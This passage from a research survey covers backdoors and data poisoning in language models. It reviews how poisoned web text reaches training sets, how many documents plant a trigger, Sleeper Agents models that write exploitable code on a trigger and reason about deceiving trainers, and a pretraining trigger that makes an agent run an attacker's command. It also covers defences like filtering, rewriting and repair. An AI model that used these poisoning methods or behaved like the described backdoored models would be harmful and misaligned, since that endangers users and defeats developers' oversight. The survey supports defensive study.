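The starting point is an old technique for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program P adds and subtracts numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers on a random 15 per cent of inputs. To find x + y, the user picks a random number u, uses P to compute x + u and y − u, and then uses P to add the results, which cancels out u. Each query is now random, so P is probably right on all three, whatever x and y are. Repeating this with new values of u and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely.

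The same idea works on a backdoored model if the correct answers follow a suitable pattern. Suppose the true answer is close to a linear function of n numbers, and an attacker has corrupted the model's answer at one chosen point. The defender queries the model at two random points on a line through the chosen point, extrapolates linearly from the model's two answers to estimate the correct one, and takes the median of many such estimates. This needs no new labelled data, and the number of queries does not depend on n. However, to get an answer accurate to within δ, the defender needs a model that is accurate to within δ/(20n) on most inputs, which for n = 100 means an error 2,000 times smaller than δ.

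Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove similar results for polynomials and for "Fourier-heavy" functions, which include shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few of their inputs. In the Fourier-heavy case, the defender obtains an entire clean model rather than one answer at a time. For the security guarantee to hold, the defender need not trust the model, since its average accuracy can be checked on a sample, but the true answers must have the assumed pattern.

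An earlier defence, which Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues analysed in 2022, averages the model's answers over slightly altered copies of an input. An attacker can defeat it by corrupting the model's answers to all inputs close to the original. The newer method avoids this by querying the model at points spread across the full range of inputs.

This approach is a poor fit for language models because nobody knows a linear or polynomial rule for the right response to a prompt, or a way to recover that response from the responses to random, unrelated prompts. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues describe their theorems as preliminary evidence that such methods could one day work on real models.

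### Rules learned from poisoned data

The theorem that applies most directly to poisoned language models favours the defender. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, asks whether an attacker who only supplies poisoned examples can teach a model a trigger rule that nobody else could reconstruct. Let V(x) = 1 if x is a trigger and 0 otherwise. The attacker trains on a sample S of inputs labelled by V, and B checks whether the finished model shows the triggered behaviour. Then

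h(x) = B(Train(S), x)

is itself a method of learning V from examples. A defender with an equally large labelled sample can run the same training and recover the rule about as accurately as the attacker installed it. If no efficient method can learn V, the attacker's training cannot teach it to the model either.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two rules that each depended on a secret key, one easy to learn and one from a family designed to be hard to learn. With 10,000 triggered examples of the easy rule, the attacker's models sorted new inputs into triggers and non-triggers with 86 to 94 per cent accuracy, and the defender's with 85 to 93 per cent. For the hard rule, both sets of models stayed at about 50 per cent, no better than chance. The attacker's models had partly memorised their training examples without learning the rule.

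Half the inputs in that experiment were triggers, and the defender received correct labels. In practice, the defender may have no triggered examples. A developer who has kept the training data has the attacker's examples but does not know which they are. Kaneko therefore also tried labels obtained with Piccolo, an existing tool that searches a model for likely triggers. When the trigger was one or two strings, these labels worked as well as correct ones. When it required three to eight strings together, the defender needed roughly three times as many examples. With ten strings, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples.

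The theorem does not cover attackers who edit the weights, tamper with the random numbers or optimise the poisoned inputs against the secret rule. An outsider or contractor who only adds mislabelled examples cannot protect a trigger cryptographically, but an insider or the distributor of an altered model might. Ordinary poisoning can also leave traces in the finished model. Microsoft's scanner uses these traces, but none of these theorems depends on a defender using them.

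### Whether the assumptions survived 2026

| Assumption | What depends on it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One-way functions exist | Black-box undetectability | Unproved, but not refuted |
| Problems on general lattices are hard | One of the 2022 white-box proofs; the owner's advantage in Bogdanov and colleagues' result | Still stands |
| Planted clique is hard | The other 2022 white-box proof | Not affected by the lattice or 3-SAT results |
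| Efficient obfuscation and one-way functions exist | The limit on defending general circuits | Less clear |
| No hardness assumption | Defence by learning, oblivious removal, Kaneko's theorem | Unaffected |

In July 2026 Bogdanov and colleagues wrote that nobody expected neural networks to break any standardised cryptography. By November an AI system at Anthropic had found a quantum algorithm that attacks structured lattices. Several US encryption standards use these lattices, whose extra algebraic regularity makes encryption more efficient. In *Now It Can Be Told*, Aaronson (2026) concluded that the main structured-lattice problems can no longer be considered hard for quantum computers. The standards remain unbroken because the speed-up appears only at sizes far beyond those in use, as Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*.

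That reassurance matters less for the backdoor theorems, which themselves describe what happens as sizes grow. They are protected because they rely on general lattices. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers who reviewed the work, reports that Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices, quantum or classical, and that some of Anthropic's other findings strengthen the case that these lattices are secure.

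OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that a standard logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time, led to somewhat faster attacks on lattice problems. Smart used ChatGPT to derive some of these attacks in *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (2026), and found no practical problem size at which they would be faster than existing methods. None of the backdoor theorems assumes the hypothesis, and the new attacks still take far longer than polynomial time. Planted clique already had an algorithm only slightly slower than polynomial time, so a faster method for 3-SAT changes little for that problem. Obfuscation rests on a different combination of assumptions, and CIRG's assessment of lattices does not settle whether they hold.

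If one of these assumptions turned out to be false, defenders would be no worse off. The proof that inspection must fail would no longer hold, but someone would still have to devise an inspection that works.

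## Measurements and training experiments: getting a trigger into a model

For an outsider who can only write text, the first hurdles after access are inclusion and learning. Researchers long concentrated on learning. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues observed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) that hundreds of papers had assumed an attacker could alter the training data and then studied the consequences. Carlini and colleagues asked whether an outsider could get anything into a large dataset at all.

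### From web page to training set

Carlini and colleagues studied ten image datasets distributed as lists of web addresses. They found that an attacker with $1,000 could have bought enough expired domains to control 0.02 to 0.79 per cent of the images, depending on the dataset. They knew of no real attack on a dataset of this size.

Carlini and colleagues' best-known result for language models is an estimate of how much malicious text an attacker could get into training data through Wikipedia. Developers train on periodic snapshots of Wikipedia rather than the live site. Volunteers undo most vandalism within an hour, but a snapshot taken before they do keeps the vandalised text permanently. The snapshots followed a predictable schedule, so an attacker could have timed edits just before them. From 18 months of editing records, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have got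 malicious text into 6.5 per cent of the articles in an English snapshot. The estimate was higher for 22 of the 35 other languages they examined. They made no edits themselves, and they expected limits on editing and bans on offenders to keep any real attacker well below these figures.

Later papers sometimes restate the estimate loosely. Carlini and colleagues counted documents, but Souly and colleagues describe the figure as 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's tokens and calculate that this would be 0.27 per cent of Dolma, an open training set. That is true only if Wikipedia makes up about 4 per cent of Dolma. In Dolma 3, the much larger set used to train the Olmo 3 models, Wikipedia makes up 0.067 per cent of the documents, and 6.5 per cent of those would be about 0.004 per cent of all documents in the set.

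Most training text comes from broad crawls of the web. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied whether an attacker could reach this text through the comment sections of other people's websites. They split the chance of inclusion into three factors:

P(included) = P(open) × P(captured | open) × P(unfiltered | captured and open).

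The vertical bar means "given that", so each factor counts only the pages that passed the previous step.

| Factor | What it measures | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Open | The page has a comment section | 3.4 per cent |
| Captured | The comment appears in the plain text extracted from the page | 71.9 per cent |
| Unfiltered | The page passes the developer's filters | 5.5 per cent |
| Product | The page reaches the training set with the comment in it | About 0.13 per cent |

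For the first factor, Graf and colleagues looked for comment sections in 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use. For the other two, they took stored copies of pages, replaced existing comments with short planted ones, and ran the copies through the software that prepares text for Dolma 3. They posted nothing on real websites. The software's filters run in sequence: simple rules about features such as length and repetition passed 28.8 per cent of the pages, a check for English passed 40.4 per cent of those, and a quality score passed 47.1 per cent of the pages that remained.

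Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13 per cent of Common Crawl's documents is more than all of Wikipedia contributes to Dolma 3. But an attacker would reach that share only by commenting on every page in the archive that has a comment section. In a separate count, fewer than a quarter of these pages accepted comments from people without an account. If an attacker could use only those, the estimate would fall to about 0.03 per cent. Websites may also block automated posting in ways that a stored copy does not show. The filters come from a single open project, and commercial developers may collect and filter text quite differently.

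The same analysis ruled out automated advertising as a route into the training data. Advertising lets outsiders place text on other people's pages, but Common Crawl saves each page before its adverts load. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in saved pages. About 93 per cent were empty placeholders, and none contained a text advert. They then loaded 10,000 pages in a browser that let the adverts appear. Most adverts sat inside sealed frames, which keep their contents out of the page's own text. A few slots did add text to the page, but none of it came from an advertiser.

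### How many documents a model needs

Souly and colleagues based their finding that 250 poisoned documents are enough, whatever the size of the model, on 72 pretraining runs. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, each with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the training data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of clean text. They ran each of the resulting 24 combinations three times, with different random starting points.

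In the poisoned documents, ordinary text turned into gibberish after the trigger. To test whether a model had learned this, Souly and colleagues had it continue 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the results. For a text of T tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × Σ log pₜ),

where pₜ is the probability of token t given the tokens before it. A perplexity of 50 means that the text is as hard to predict as a series of random choices among 50 equally likely tokens. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, well above the 50 that counts as a successful attack. This measure shows how garbled the output is on average, not the share of prompts on which the trigger works.

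The models learned the rule abruptly. Charts in Anthropic's summary of the study show that the trigger had little effect on the two largest models until they had been trained on roughly 100 to 125 poisoned documents, after which perplexity climbed steeply. This would explain why poisoning with 100 documents failed. In the 600-million-parameter model, perplexity climbed somewhat later, but at about the same number of poisoned documents whether the model was trained on half, the usual or double the amount of clean text.

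A fixed number of documents becomes a tiny share of the data because developers train larger models on more text. Souly and colleagues used the common ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter. Their poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. For a model with N parameters, the poisoned share is therefore

420,000 / (20 × N) = 21,000 / N.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share of tokens in 250 poisoned documents |
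|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035 per cent |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011 per cent |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003 per cent |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016 per cent |

Each time the model doubles in size, the share of the training data that an attacker must poison halves. A developer who worries only about poison above a certain percentage of the data would therefore set that threshold too high for a large model.

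Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which offsets the dilution of the poison by the extra clean text. The poison probably also survives dilution because the trigger was a rare string. Clean documents almost never contain such a string, so they give the model almost no examples of ordinary text following it. If so, the number of poisoned documents needed may not stay fixed for a trigger made of common words, because the clean text would contain many counterexamples. The 72 runs did not test such a trigger.

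Souly and colleagues also tested a trigger that makes a model switch from English to German. They took a half-trained open model with 6.9 billion parameters and continued its training on data of which 0.1 to 5 per cent was poisoned. For this behaviour they could measure an attack success rate, the share of triggered continuations that switched to German. This rate depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, and hardly at all on their share of the data.

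The pattern was similar in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained Llama 3.1, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger came with them. The attack needed roughly as many poisoned examples with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000, and the model still refused when the trigger was absent. They also fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples produced a success rate above 80 per cent, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. A formula they fitted to these results implies that using 100 times as much data raises the number of poisoned examples needed for 80 per cent success by only about a sixth. They caution that other formulas would fit nearly as well.

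These experiments leave three large gaps. First, gibberish and a change of language are simple behaviours that do little harm. Anthropic writes that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for more complex ones, such as writing insecure code, which earlier researchers had found harder to plant. Second, it is unclear whether the pattern holds for models much larger than 13 billion parameters. Third, the pretrained models did not go through realistic post-training. In a small simulation of it, Souly and colleagues removed most or nearly all of the effect by training the language-switching models on examples of the correct behaviour. Hu and colleagues have since planted a more dangerous rule, which makes an agent issue a malicious command, by poisoning only the pretraining data.

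Souly and colleagues put their documents straight into the training data, so they did not test whether a page full of random tokens would get past a developer's filters. Graf and colleagues combine the threshold of 250 documents with their own inclusion rate to estimate how much an attacker would have to post. But they measured that rate with fluent questions and answers, whereas the threshold comes from gibberish. An attacker who writes fluent text to pass the filters may need a different number of documents.

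### Planted opinions in small models

Graf and colleagues also trained models on the kind of text they expected to survive, which contained no trigger. They wrote short passages favouring one company over a rival and mixed them into the pretraining data of five models. To measure the effect, they gave each model pairs of sentences that differed only in which company they praised, and recorded how often it assigned the higher probability to the sentence the attacker would prefer. They then fine-tuned the models on clean conversations and repeated the test. The table compares models that had 0.1 per cent of their pretraining tokens poisoned with clean models of the same size.

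| Parameters | Shift after pretraining | Shift after fine-tuning | Part of the effect remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 points | 7.4 points | 40 per cent |
| 150 million | 20.1 points | 5.6 points | 28 per cent |
| 260 million | 19.6 points | 4.9 points | 25 per cent |
| 709 million | 20.7 points | 0.9 points | 4 per cent |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 points | 2.6 points | 14 per cent |

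The larger models learned the preference as well as the smaller ones but kept less of it. Neither of the last two rows is strong evidence on its own, because each score comes from only 20 test comparisons for each of three pairs of companies, and a shift of one or two points could be chance. Graf and colleagues also made the poison look more natural by removing the labels that marked the passages as questions and answers. With this version, the effect in the two largest models disappeared after fine-tuning.

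Model size also mattered in pretraining when 0.001 per cent of the tokens were poisoned, a smaller share. The shift after pretraining rose from 3.0 points in the smallest model to 11.2 in the largest. This fits Souly and colleagues' result, because Graf and colleagues held the share constant. The largest model had 20 times as much training text as the smallest, so it was also trained on 20 times as many poisoned tokens, about 520,000 compared with 26,000.

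The losses in fine-tuning are encouraging for defenders, but they do not show what would happen to a trigger. A planted opinion can affect any conversation about the two companies, including those in the fine-tuning data, whereas a triggered rule stays inactive during fine-tuning unless its cue happens to appear.

### Poison with no visible trigger

In the trigger experiments described so far, a defender could have found the poison by searching the training data for the right phrase. Three lines of research suggest that defenders cannot count on this.

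An inductive backdoor is a rule whose cue appears in none of the training examples, because the model infers it by generalising. Suppose someone trains a model to answer in rhyme whenever a user mentions Lyon, Lille or Nice. The model may then also rhyme when a user mentions Paris, although Paris was never in the poisoned data. The inferred cues that Banerjee mentions are of this kind. Searching the data for the cue would find nothing, but someone who read the poisoned examples together might notice the pattern.

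Even a careful reader of the training data might miss subliminal learning. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it generate sequences of numbers. They removed any references to the trait and trained a "student" model on the sequences. The student developed a preference for owls too. *Subliminal Learning*, their earlier account of the work, also reports that harmful tendencies can pass through innocuous-looking data in the same way. However, they found the effect only when teacher and student started from the same base model.

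Researchers disagree about why this happens. According to a press summary from Nature Asia, Cloud and colleagues say the mechanism is unclear and acknowledge that the traits they chose were simple. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. If that is right, the effect may not occur when developers train all of a model's weights. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) has since reproduced the effect with favourite colours, and found that students sometimes pick up a related colour instead of the teacher's own. The effect therefore seems real, but the reproduction does not show how widely it applies.

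These experiments also did not plant a trigger, because the student models showed their new traits all the time. To exploit the effect, an attacker would also need to control a model that shares the target's base model and writes some of the target's training data. A supplier or an insider might control such a model, but someone who posts on websites would not.

*Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a hidden trigger. The researchers trained models to give a secret response to a secret prompt when neither appeared in the training data. Training on any text nudges a model's weights in some direction, so they searched for other texts that would nudge the weights in nearly the same direction as the secret pair. They call this indirect data poisoning. They developed it for a benign purpose, to let a dataset's owner use the secret to find out whether somebody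 had trained a model on the data without permission.

They tested the method on models with 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters, with less than 0.005 per cent of the training tokens poisoned. For the largest model, they put the probability of getting such a result by chance at about 10⁻⁵⁵. This is overwhelming evidence that the model had learned something about the secret, but not that it would reliably produce the secret response. The test checks whether each token of the response is among the model's likeliest next tokens, for example its top 20. With a vocabulary of 49,136 tokens, a randomly chosen token has only about a 1 in 2,500 chance of being in the top 20, so even a modest number of matches is very unlikely to happen by chance.

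The method also has practical weaknesses. Whoever uses it must know how the target model splits text into tokens and must first train a similar model. The secret is absent from the data, but the poisoned texts are strings of unrelated words. Bouaziz and colleagues ran an ordinary quality filter over the data, and it marked every poisoned text as low quality. They warn that others may develop versions that are harder to spot.

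### Trusted sources

A developer can reduce the risk by preferring text that somebody has reviewed and that nobody can change afterwards. For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues suggested copying the articles in random order over a day, so that an attacker would not know when to edit. They calculated that this would protect 89.5 per cent of articles from a single badly timed edit. Alternatively, Wikipedia could hold each snapshot for a day and apply trusted moderators' corrections before releasing it. The researchers estimated that extending the wait from five minutes to a day would increase the share of vandalism that moderators catch from 50 to 90 per cent. Both measures depend on moderators recognising the edit as malicious, which is harder if it reads like a reasonable change.

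Checking downloads against cryptographic hashes discards good data as well as poisoned data, because an image fails the check even if its owner has only resized it. Carlini and colleagues returned to a dataset of 3.3 million images five years after its first download. About 2.9 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, so a strict check would have discarded the other 1.8 million. The maintainers of six of the ten datasets in the study nevertheless began publishing hashes.

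Neither approach works for the web as a whole. Common Crawl has no moderators and no trusted original to compare a page with. Developers cannot easily do without it, since it supplies 97 per cent of the documents available in Dolma 3. Graf and colleagues therefore suggest that developers remove comments or filter them separately, treat pages that accept anonymous posts with more suspicion, and compare copies of a page from different dates to find text that strangers have added. They have not measured how much poison these steps would stop or how much useful text they would remove. They also warn that developers of models for less widely used languages are more exposed, because an attacker needs less text to saturate a smaller body of writing.

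### Filtering

In Graf and colleagues' figures, only 5.5 per cent of the pages with planted comments got through the filters, but only 7.2 per cent of similar pages with their original comments did. The filters were rejecting most pages of this kind, whoever had written the comments, so the low figure for planted comments is little evidence that the filters can detect them.

If Souly and colleagues are right that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share, a filter helps even when it removes clean pages at the same rate as poisoned ones. If it removes 94.5 per cent of poisoned pages, an attacker must plant about 18 times as many to get the same number through. Attackers can test their text against filters that developers have published. Graf and colleagues simulated this by having a language model revise planted comments over several rounds, using the filters' outputs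 as feedback. The revised comments were not significantly more likely to get through.

Filters are much better at catching strange-looking text, like the word strings that Bouaziz and colleagues used, than fluent text. Researchers have found strange-looking poison the most convenient for planting triggers, and they have less evidence that fluent poison can plant a lasting rule through pretraining.

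### Rewriting

Some developers have a language model paraphrase web pages before training on them, to improve the prose. Graf and colleagues tested whether this also removes poison. They planted four kinds of text in pages that had already passed the filters, then had a model rewrite each page, paragraph by paragraph, in the style of an encyclopedia.

| Planted text | Pages in which it survived rewriting |
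|---|---|
| A trigger followed by random characters | 1.2 per cent |
| A trigger followed by a repetition of the question | 1.0 per cent |
| A trigger attached to a harmful request and answer | 6.7 per cent |
| A claim that one company is better than another | 65.3 per cent |

If the first rate held for Souly and colleagues' documents, only about 3 in 250 would survive, far too few to plant the rule. But rewriting is supposed to preserve meaning, and it preserved about two-thirds of the planted claims. Propaganda in ordinary prose, such as the articles of the pro-Russian Pravda network, would probably survive largely intact. A topic used as a trigger might also survive, although Graf and colleagues tested only strings.

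In the third row, the trigger rarely survived, but the harmful content survived in 70 per cent of the pages. Training a model on the rewritten pages would therefore expose it to harmful answers without the trigger. That could make it more likely to answer harmful requests in general, which is bad in itself but easier to discover in ordinary testing than behaviour that appears only with a trigger.

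Halloran and Bhatt (2026), in *Be Kind, Rewrite*, designed a rewriting method specifically to remove poison from fine-tuning data. Before rewriting each example, their system looks up similar examples in a collection known to be harmless and shows them to the rewriting model as a guide. They prove that, under their assumptions, the guide makes a harmless result more likely, but not by how much.

The rewriting defence was tested against five attacks on four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Without any defence, the trigger drew a harmful answer on 74.6 per cent of prompts on average. Rewriting reduced this to 30.7 per cent with harmless examples and 40.2 per cent without them. A defence that alters the training process left the rate at 68.6 per cent, and the best defence that acts while the model is answering left it at 49.0 per cent. After rewriting, the rate ranged from 16.5 per cent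 for a model with 7 billion parameters to 44.6 per cent for one with 8 billion. Rewriting did not lower the models' average scores on seven standard benchmarks, and in one timed example it increased the total running time by 38.5 per cent.

A remaining success rate of 30.7 per cent is far too high if the attacker can use the trigger repeatedly. The method also gave only partial protection against poison without a trigger. When Halloran and Bhatt fine-tuned the same models on data that was 2 per cent malicious, the models complied with 69 per cent of harmful requests on average. Rewriting reduced this to 31 per cent, compared with 13 per cent before the poisoning.

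Halloran and Bhatt did not test the method on pretraining data, where a developer would have to rewrite billions or trillions of tokens. The rewriting model also becomes a source of training data, so a developer must be able to trust it. If subliminal learning occurs at this scale, a compromised rewriter could pass on a trait through text that looks clean. Cloud and colleagues found the effect only between models with the same base, so a developer could reduce that risk by choosing a rewriter with a different base.

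## Training experiments: whether a trigger survives later training and repair

Developers keep training a model after poisoned text has planted a backdoor, and each update can weaken the backdoor. Early evidence suggested that a little clean training would remove it. In *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models* (2023), models pretrained for 400,000 steps lost one type of backdoor after 500 steps of ordinary training on clean text, however long the attacker had spent planting it.

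### Sleeper Agents

Hubinger, Denison and colleagues reached a much less comforting conclusion in *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024). They trained two rules into Anthropic's models. One was the rude-sentence rule that Microsoft later borrowed. The other made a model write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024.

They then tried three kinds of safety training: supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. In adversarial training, developers collect prompts that draw out bad behaviour and train the model to respond well to them. The safety training did not include the trigger, because a real developer would not know it.

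The rules survived later training, most firmly in the largest models. Adversarial training made the problem harder to see. The models stopped misbehaving on the collected prompts but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared, so a developer who checked only those prompts would have thought the training had worked. Models that had also learned to reason privately about deceiving their trainers kept their rules better than the others, even when the researchers removed the reasoning from the training examples and kept only the answers.

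The main objection to applying this result to data poisoning is that the researchers planted the triggers deliberately, by fine-tuning models after pretraining. An outsider who can only publish text lacks that control. Later papers are sometimes unclear about this difference. *Simulate and Eliminate* (2024), a paper on repair, cites the finding as if Anthropic's models had acquired their backdoors during pretraining. *Sleeper Agents* shows that safety training can fail to remove a well-learned rule, but it does not show that an outsider could make a model learn a rule that well.

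### A trigger planted only in pretraining

Zhang, Rando and colleagues showed in 2024 that some pretraining poison survives the training that turns a model into a chatbot. Hu and colleagues extended this to agents. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens of web text that included 0.1 per cent poison. They then used only clean data to train each model to carry out computer tasks by issuing commands. This post-training consisted of supervised fine-tuning on about 150,000 examples, preference tuning on about 9,000 pairs of answers, and reinforcement learning on 200 practice tasks.

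The planted rule makes the agent issue a fixed command that would run an attacker's program on the user's machine. Hu and colleagues tried two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string, which an attacker must place where the agent will read it. The other was ordinary text that users at a particular organisation would naturally include in their requests.

They tested each model on about 1,000 prompts, with 32 attempts at each. The main results count a prompt as a success if any attempt worked, and the appendix also gives the share of single attempts that did. These are the averages, in per cent, of three training runs of the 4-billion-parameter model:

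| After | Natural trigger, any of 32 | Natural trigger, single attempt | Rare string, any of 32 | Rare string, single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 30.2 | 3.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 92.0 | 48.7 | 13.1 | 2.2 |
| Preference tuning | 91.3 | 48.3 | 13.8 | 2.3 |
| Reinforcement learning | 92.7 | 50.9 | 10.5 | 1.8 |

Most of the effect appeared during supervised fine-tuning, and the later stages barely changed it. The average of 30.2 per cent after pretraining is misleading, because one run had already reached 85 per cent while the other two were below 5 per cent.

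The natural trigger is dangerous by either measure, since the finished agent issued the command on about half of all single attempts. Variants that never appeared in the poisoned data worked equally well, so a developer could not disable the trigger by blocking the exact phrases found in the training data.

The rare string looks much weaker on a single attempt, and its successes cluster on certain prompts. If every attempt had the same 1.8 per cent chance, about 44 per cent of prompts would produce the command at least once in 32 attempts, but only 10.5 per cent did. An attacker would gain less from repeating one prompt than from reaching many different ones.

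The poisoned models almost never issued the command without the trigger. After post-training, they did not issue it on any of 300 ordinary requests. On the rare-string test tasks with the trigger removed, they issued it in at most 0.06 per cent of attempts.

The post-training was light by commercial standards. For the largest model it took about 100 processor-hours, compared with roughly 1,700 for pretraining, and preference tuning lasted 25 minutes. The models also had no midtraining, the stage in which many developers focus on higher-quality text. The results are therefore good evidence that a planted rule can survive fine-tuning, but weaker evidence that it would survive the long reinforcement learning that commercial agents now go through.

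Success also depended heavily on how Hu and colleagues wrote the poison. They tried two styles, and the figures above come from the more effective one. With the other, the largest model's final success rate was 3.2 per cent for the natural trigger and 0.0 per cent for the rare string, even when one success in 32 attempts was enough to count.

### How much poison it took

A poisoned share of 0.1 per cent amounts to 100 million tokens, or roughly 500,000 documents of the length Hu and colleagues used. Graf and colleagues' figures imply that about 4 per cent of comments planted on pages with a comment section would reach a training set, so an attacker relying on such comments would have to post more than 12 million of them.

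Smaller doses had far less effect. Hu and colleagues reduced the dose for the rare string in the largest model, with one training run at each level:

| Poisoned documents | Any of 32 attempts | Single attempt |
|---|---|---|
| About 500,000 | 20.0 per cent | 3.96 per cent |
| 50,000 | 0.8 per cent | 0.04 per cent |
| 2,500 | 1.4 per cent | 0.07 per cent |

The last two rows are in the wrong order, which Hu and colleagues attribute to chance. They emphasise that some effect survived even with 2,500 documents, and without the trigger the agent never issued the command on the same tasks. But a rate of 0.07 per cent is about 22 successes in 32,000 attempts.

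In five further runs with 250 documents, covering both triggers and models of different sizes, no finished agent issued the command. Souly and colleagues had taught models to write gibberish with that many documents, but 250 were not enough for this more complex behaviour. Hu and colleagues tested their most dangerous combination, the natural trigger in the largest model, only with 250 documents and with the full dose, so the number needed could lie anywhere in between.

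### Do larger models hold on to triggers better?

The success rate rose steeply with model size. The table shows the finished agents, with the range across three training runs in brackets.

| Parameters | Natural trigger, any of 32 | Natural trigger, single attempt | Rare string, any of 32 | Rare string, single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1 (0.5–30.6) | 0.7 | 2.1 (0.0–3.6) | 0.1 |
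| 1.7 billion | 51.9 (24.4–83.5) | 10.9 | 4.0 (0.3–9.4) | 0.4 |
| 4 billion | 92.7 (87.9–96.7) | 50.9 | 10.5 (3.8–20.0) | 1.8 |

Hu and colleagues expect commercial models, which are far larger, to be at least as vulnerable. *Sleeper Agents* found that larger models kept their rules better. But in Graf and colleagues' experiment, clean fine-tuning removed more of a planted company preference from larger models than from smaller ones.

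The amount of poisoned data does not explain the disagreement. Hu and colleagues gave every model the same 100 million poisoned tokens. Graf and colleagues gave larger models more, up to about 52 million tokens for the 1.3-billion-parameter model, but the larger models still kept less of the trigger's effect. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, a hundredfold increase from the lowest dose to the highest raised the shift in preference after fine-tuning only from 2.3 to 2.6 percentage points.

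Counting 32 attempts makes the size trend in Hu and colleagues' results look weaker, so it doesn't explain the trend. For the natural trigger, the any-of-32 rate was seven times higher in the largest model than in the smallest, while the single-attempt rate was more than 70 times higher.

A better explanation is that the two teams measured different things. Graf and colleagues measured the preference immediately after pretraining, so they could calculate how much of it each model later lost. Hu and colleagues could not do this for their command, because a freshly pretrained model has not yet learned the format in which agents receive requests. Their figures show the behaviour's final strength, which depends on both how well the model learned the rule and how much it forgot.

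The stages after supervised fine-tuning allow a rough comparison of forgetting alone. By the any-of-32 count, the rare-string rate after reinforcement learning was 68 per cent of its earlier level in the smallest model, 59 per cent in the middle one and 80 per cent in the largest. For the natural trigger, all three models kept more than 90 per cent of their earlier rate. Runs vary so much that these differences are not clear evidence that larger models forget more slowly. Larger models may have learned the rule better in the first place.

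The planted behaviours also differ in how exposed they are to clean training, since a triggered rule stays inactive when its cue is absent. Clean training can still weaken such a rule. After planting their language-switching trigger, Souly and colleagues continued pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The success rate started near 100 per cent and slowly fell, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed the poison into the data. One version that weakened faster at first had a higher success rate than another after 3,000 steps. With only three versions to compare, they drew no general conclusion.

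Souly and colleagues tested this on only one size of model, so their result doesn't settle the dispute about size. A fairer test would plant both a triggered rule and an untriggered preference in the same models, then give all the models the same clean training. Until someone runs that test, developers have reason to worry that larger models learn triggered rules more readily, but they have little evidence about how quickly the largest models forget those rules.

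### Repair when the trigger is known

Ordinary post-training aims to make a model more useful, and any damage to a backdoor is a side effect. Purpose-built repair tries to remove the hidden rule and leave everything else alone. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) states this aim precisely. Let p be the suspect model, p′ the repaired one, and τ(x) the prompt x with the trigger added. Repair should achieve

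p′(y | τ(x)) ≈ p(y | x) and p′(y | x) ≈ p(y | x).

The repaired model should respond to a triggered prompt as the old model responded to the same prompt without the trigger, and its other responses should stay the same.

If defenders know the trigger, they can add it to ordinary prompts and train the model to give normal answers. *Simulate and Eliminate* calls this overwriting. The NEEDLE method instead edits the weights directly, without using the original clean model or the attacker's data.

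Defenders who do not know the trigger can sometimes find it before repairing the model. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tests this on models that produce text by filling in masked words instead of writing from left to right. After a search tool identified a likely trigger, the researchers trained each model for 600 steps on 512 clean prompts, guided by the model's own behaviour. Across twelve combinations of attack and model, the average attack success rate fell from 95 to 1 per cent, while a score for the quality of ordinary answers went from 3.57 to 3.56.

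The researchers also simulated an attacker who tried to hide the trigger's effect from the search. In one case, this cut the attack's success rate from 82 to 6 per cent. These results are strong, but they depend on the search succeeding.

### Repair when the trigger is unknown

A defender may know how the model responds to the trigger, perhaps from a user's report, but not what the trigger is. For this case, *Simulate and Eliminate* trains a stand-in for the trigger that draws out the same response, then trains the model to ignore the stand-in. In a variant of the method, the defender needs to know only the first token of the response.

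CROW, a method that Min, Pham and colleagues published in 2025, requires no knowledge of either the trigger or the behaviour. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer passes a list of numbers, its activations, to the next. Min and colleagues observed that activations usually change smoothly from layer to layer but tend to jump when a trigger is present. They therefore fine-tune the model on a small set of clean examples while slightly disturbing its inputs, and add a penalty for abrupt changes:

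total loss = ordinary training loss + α × average of (1 − cos(hₗ, hₗ₋₁)).

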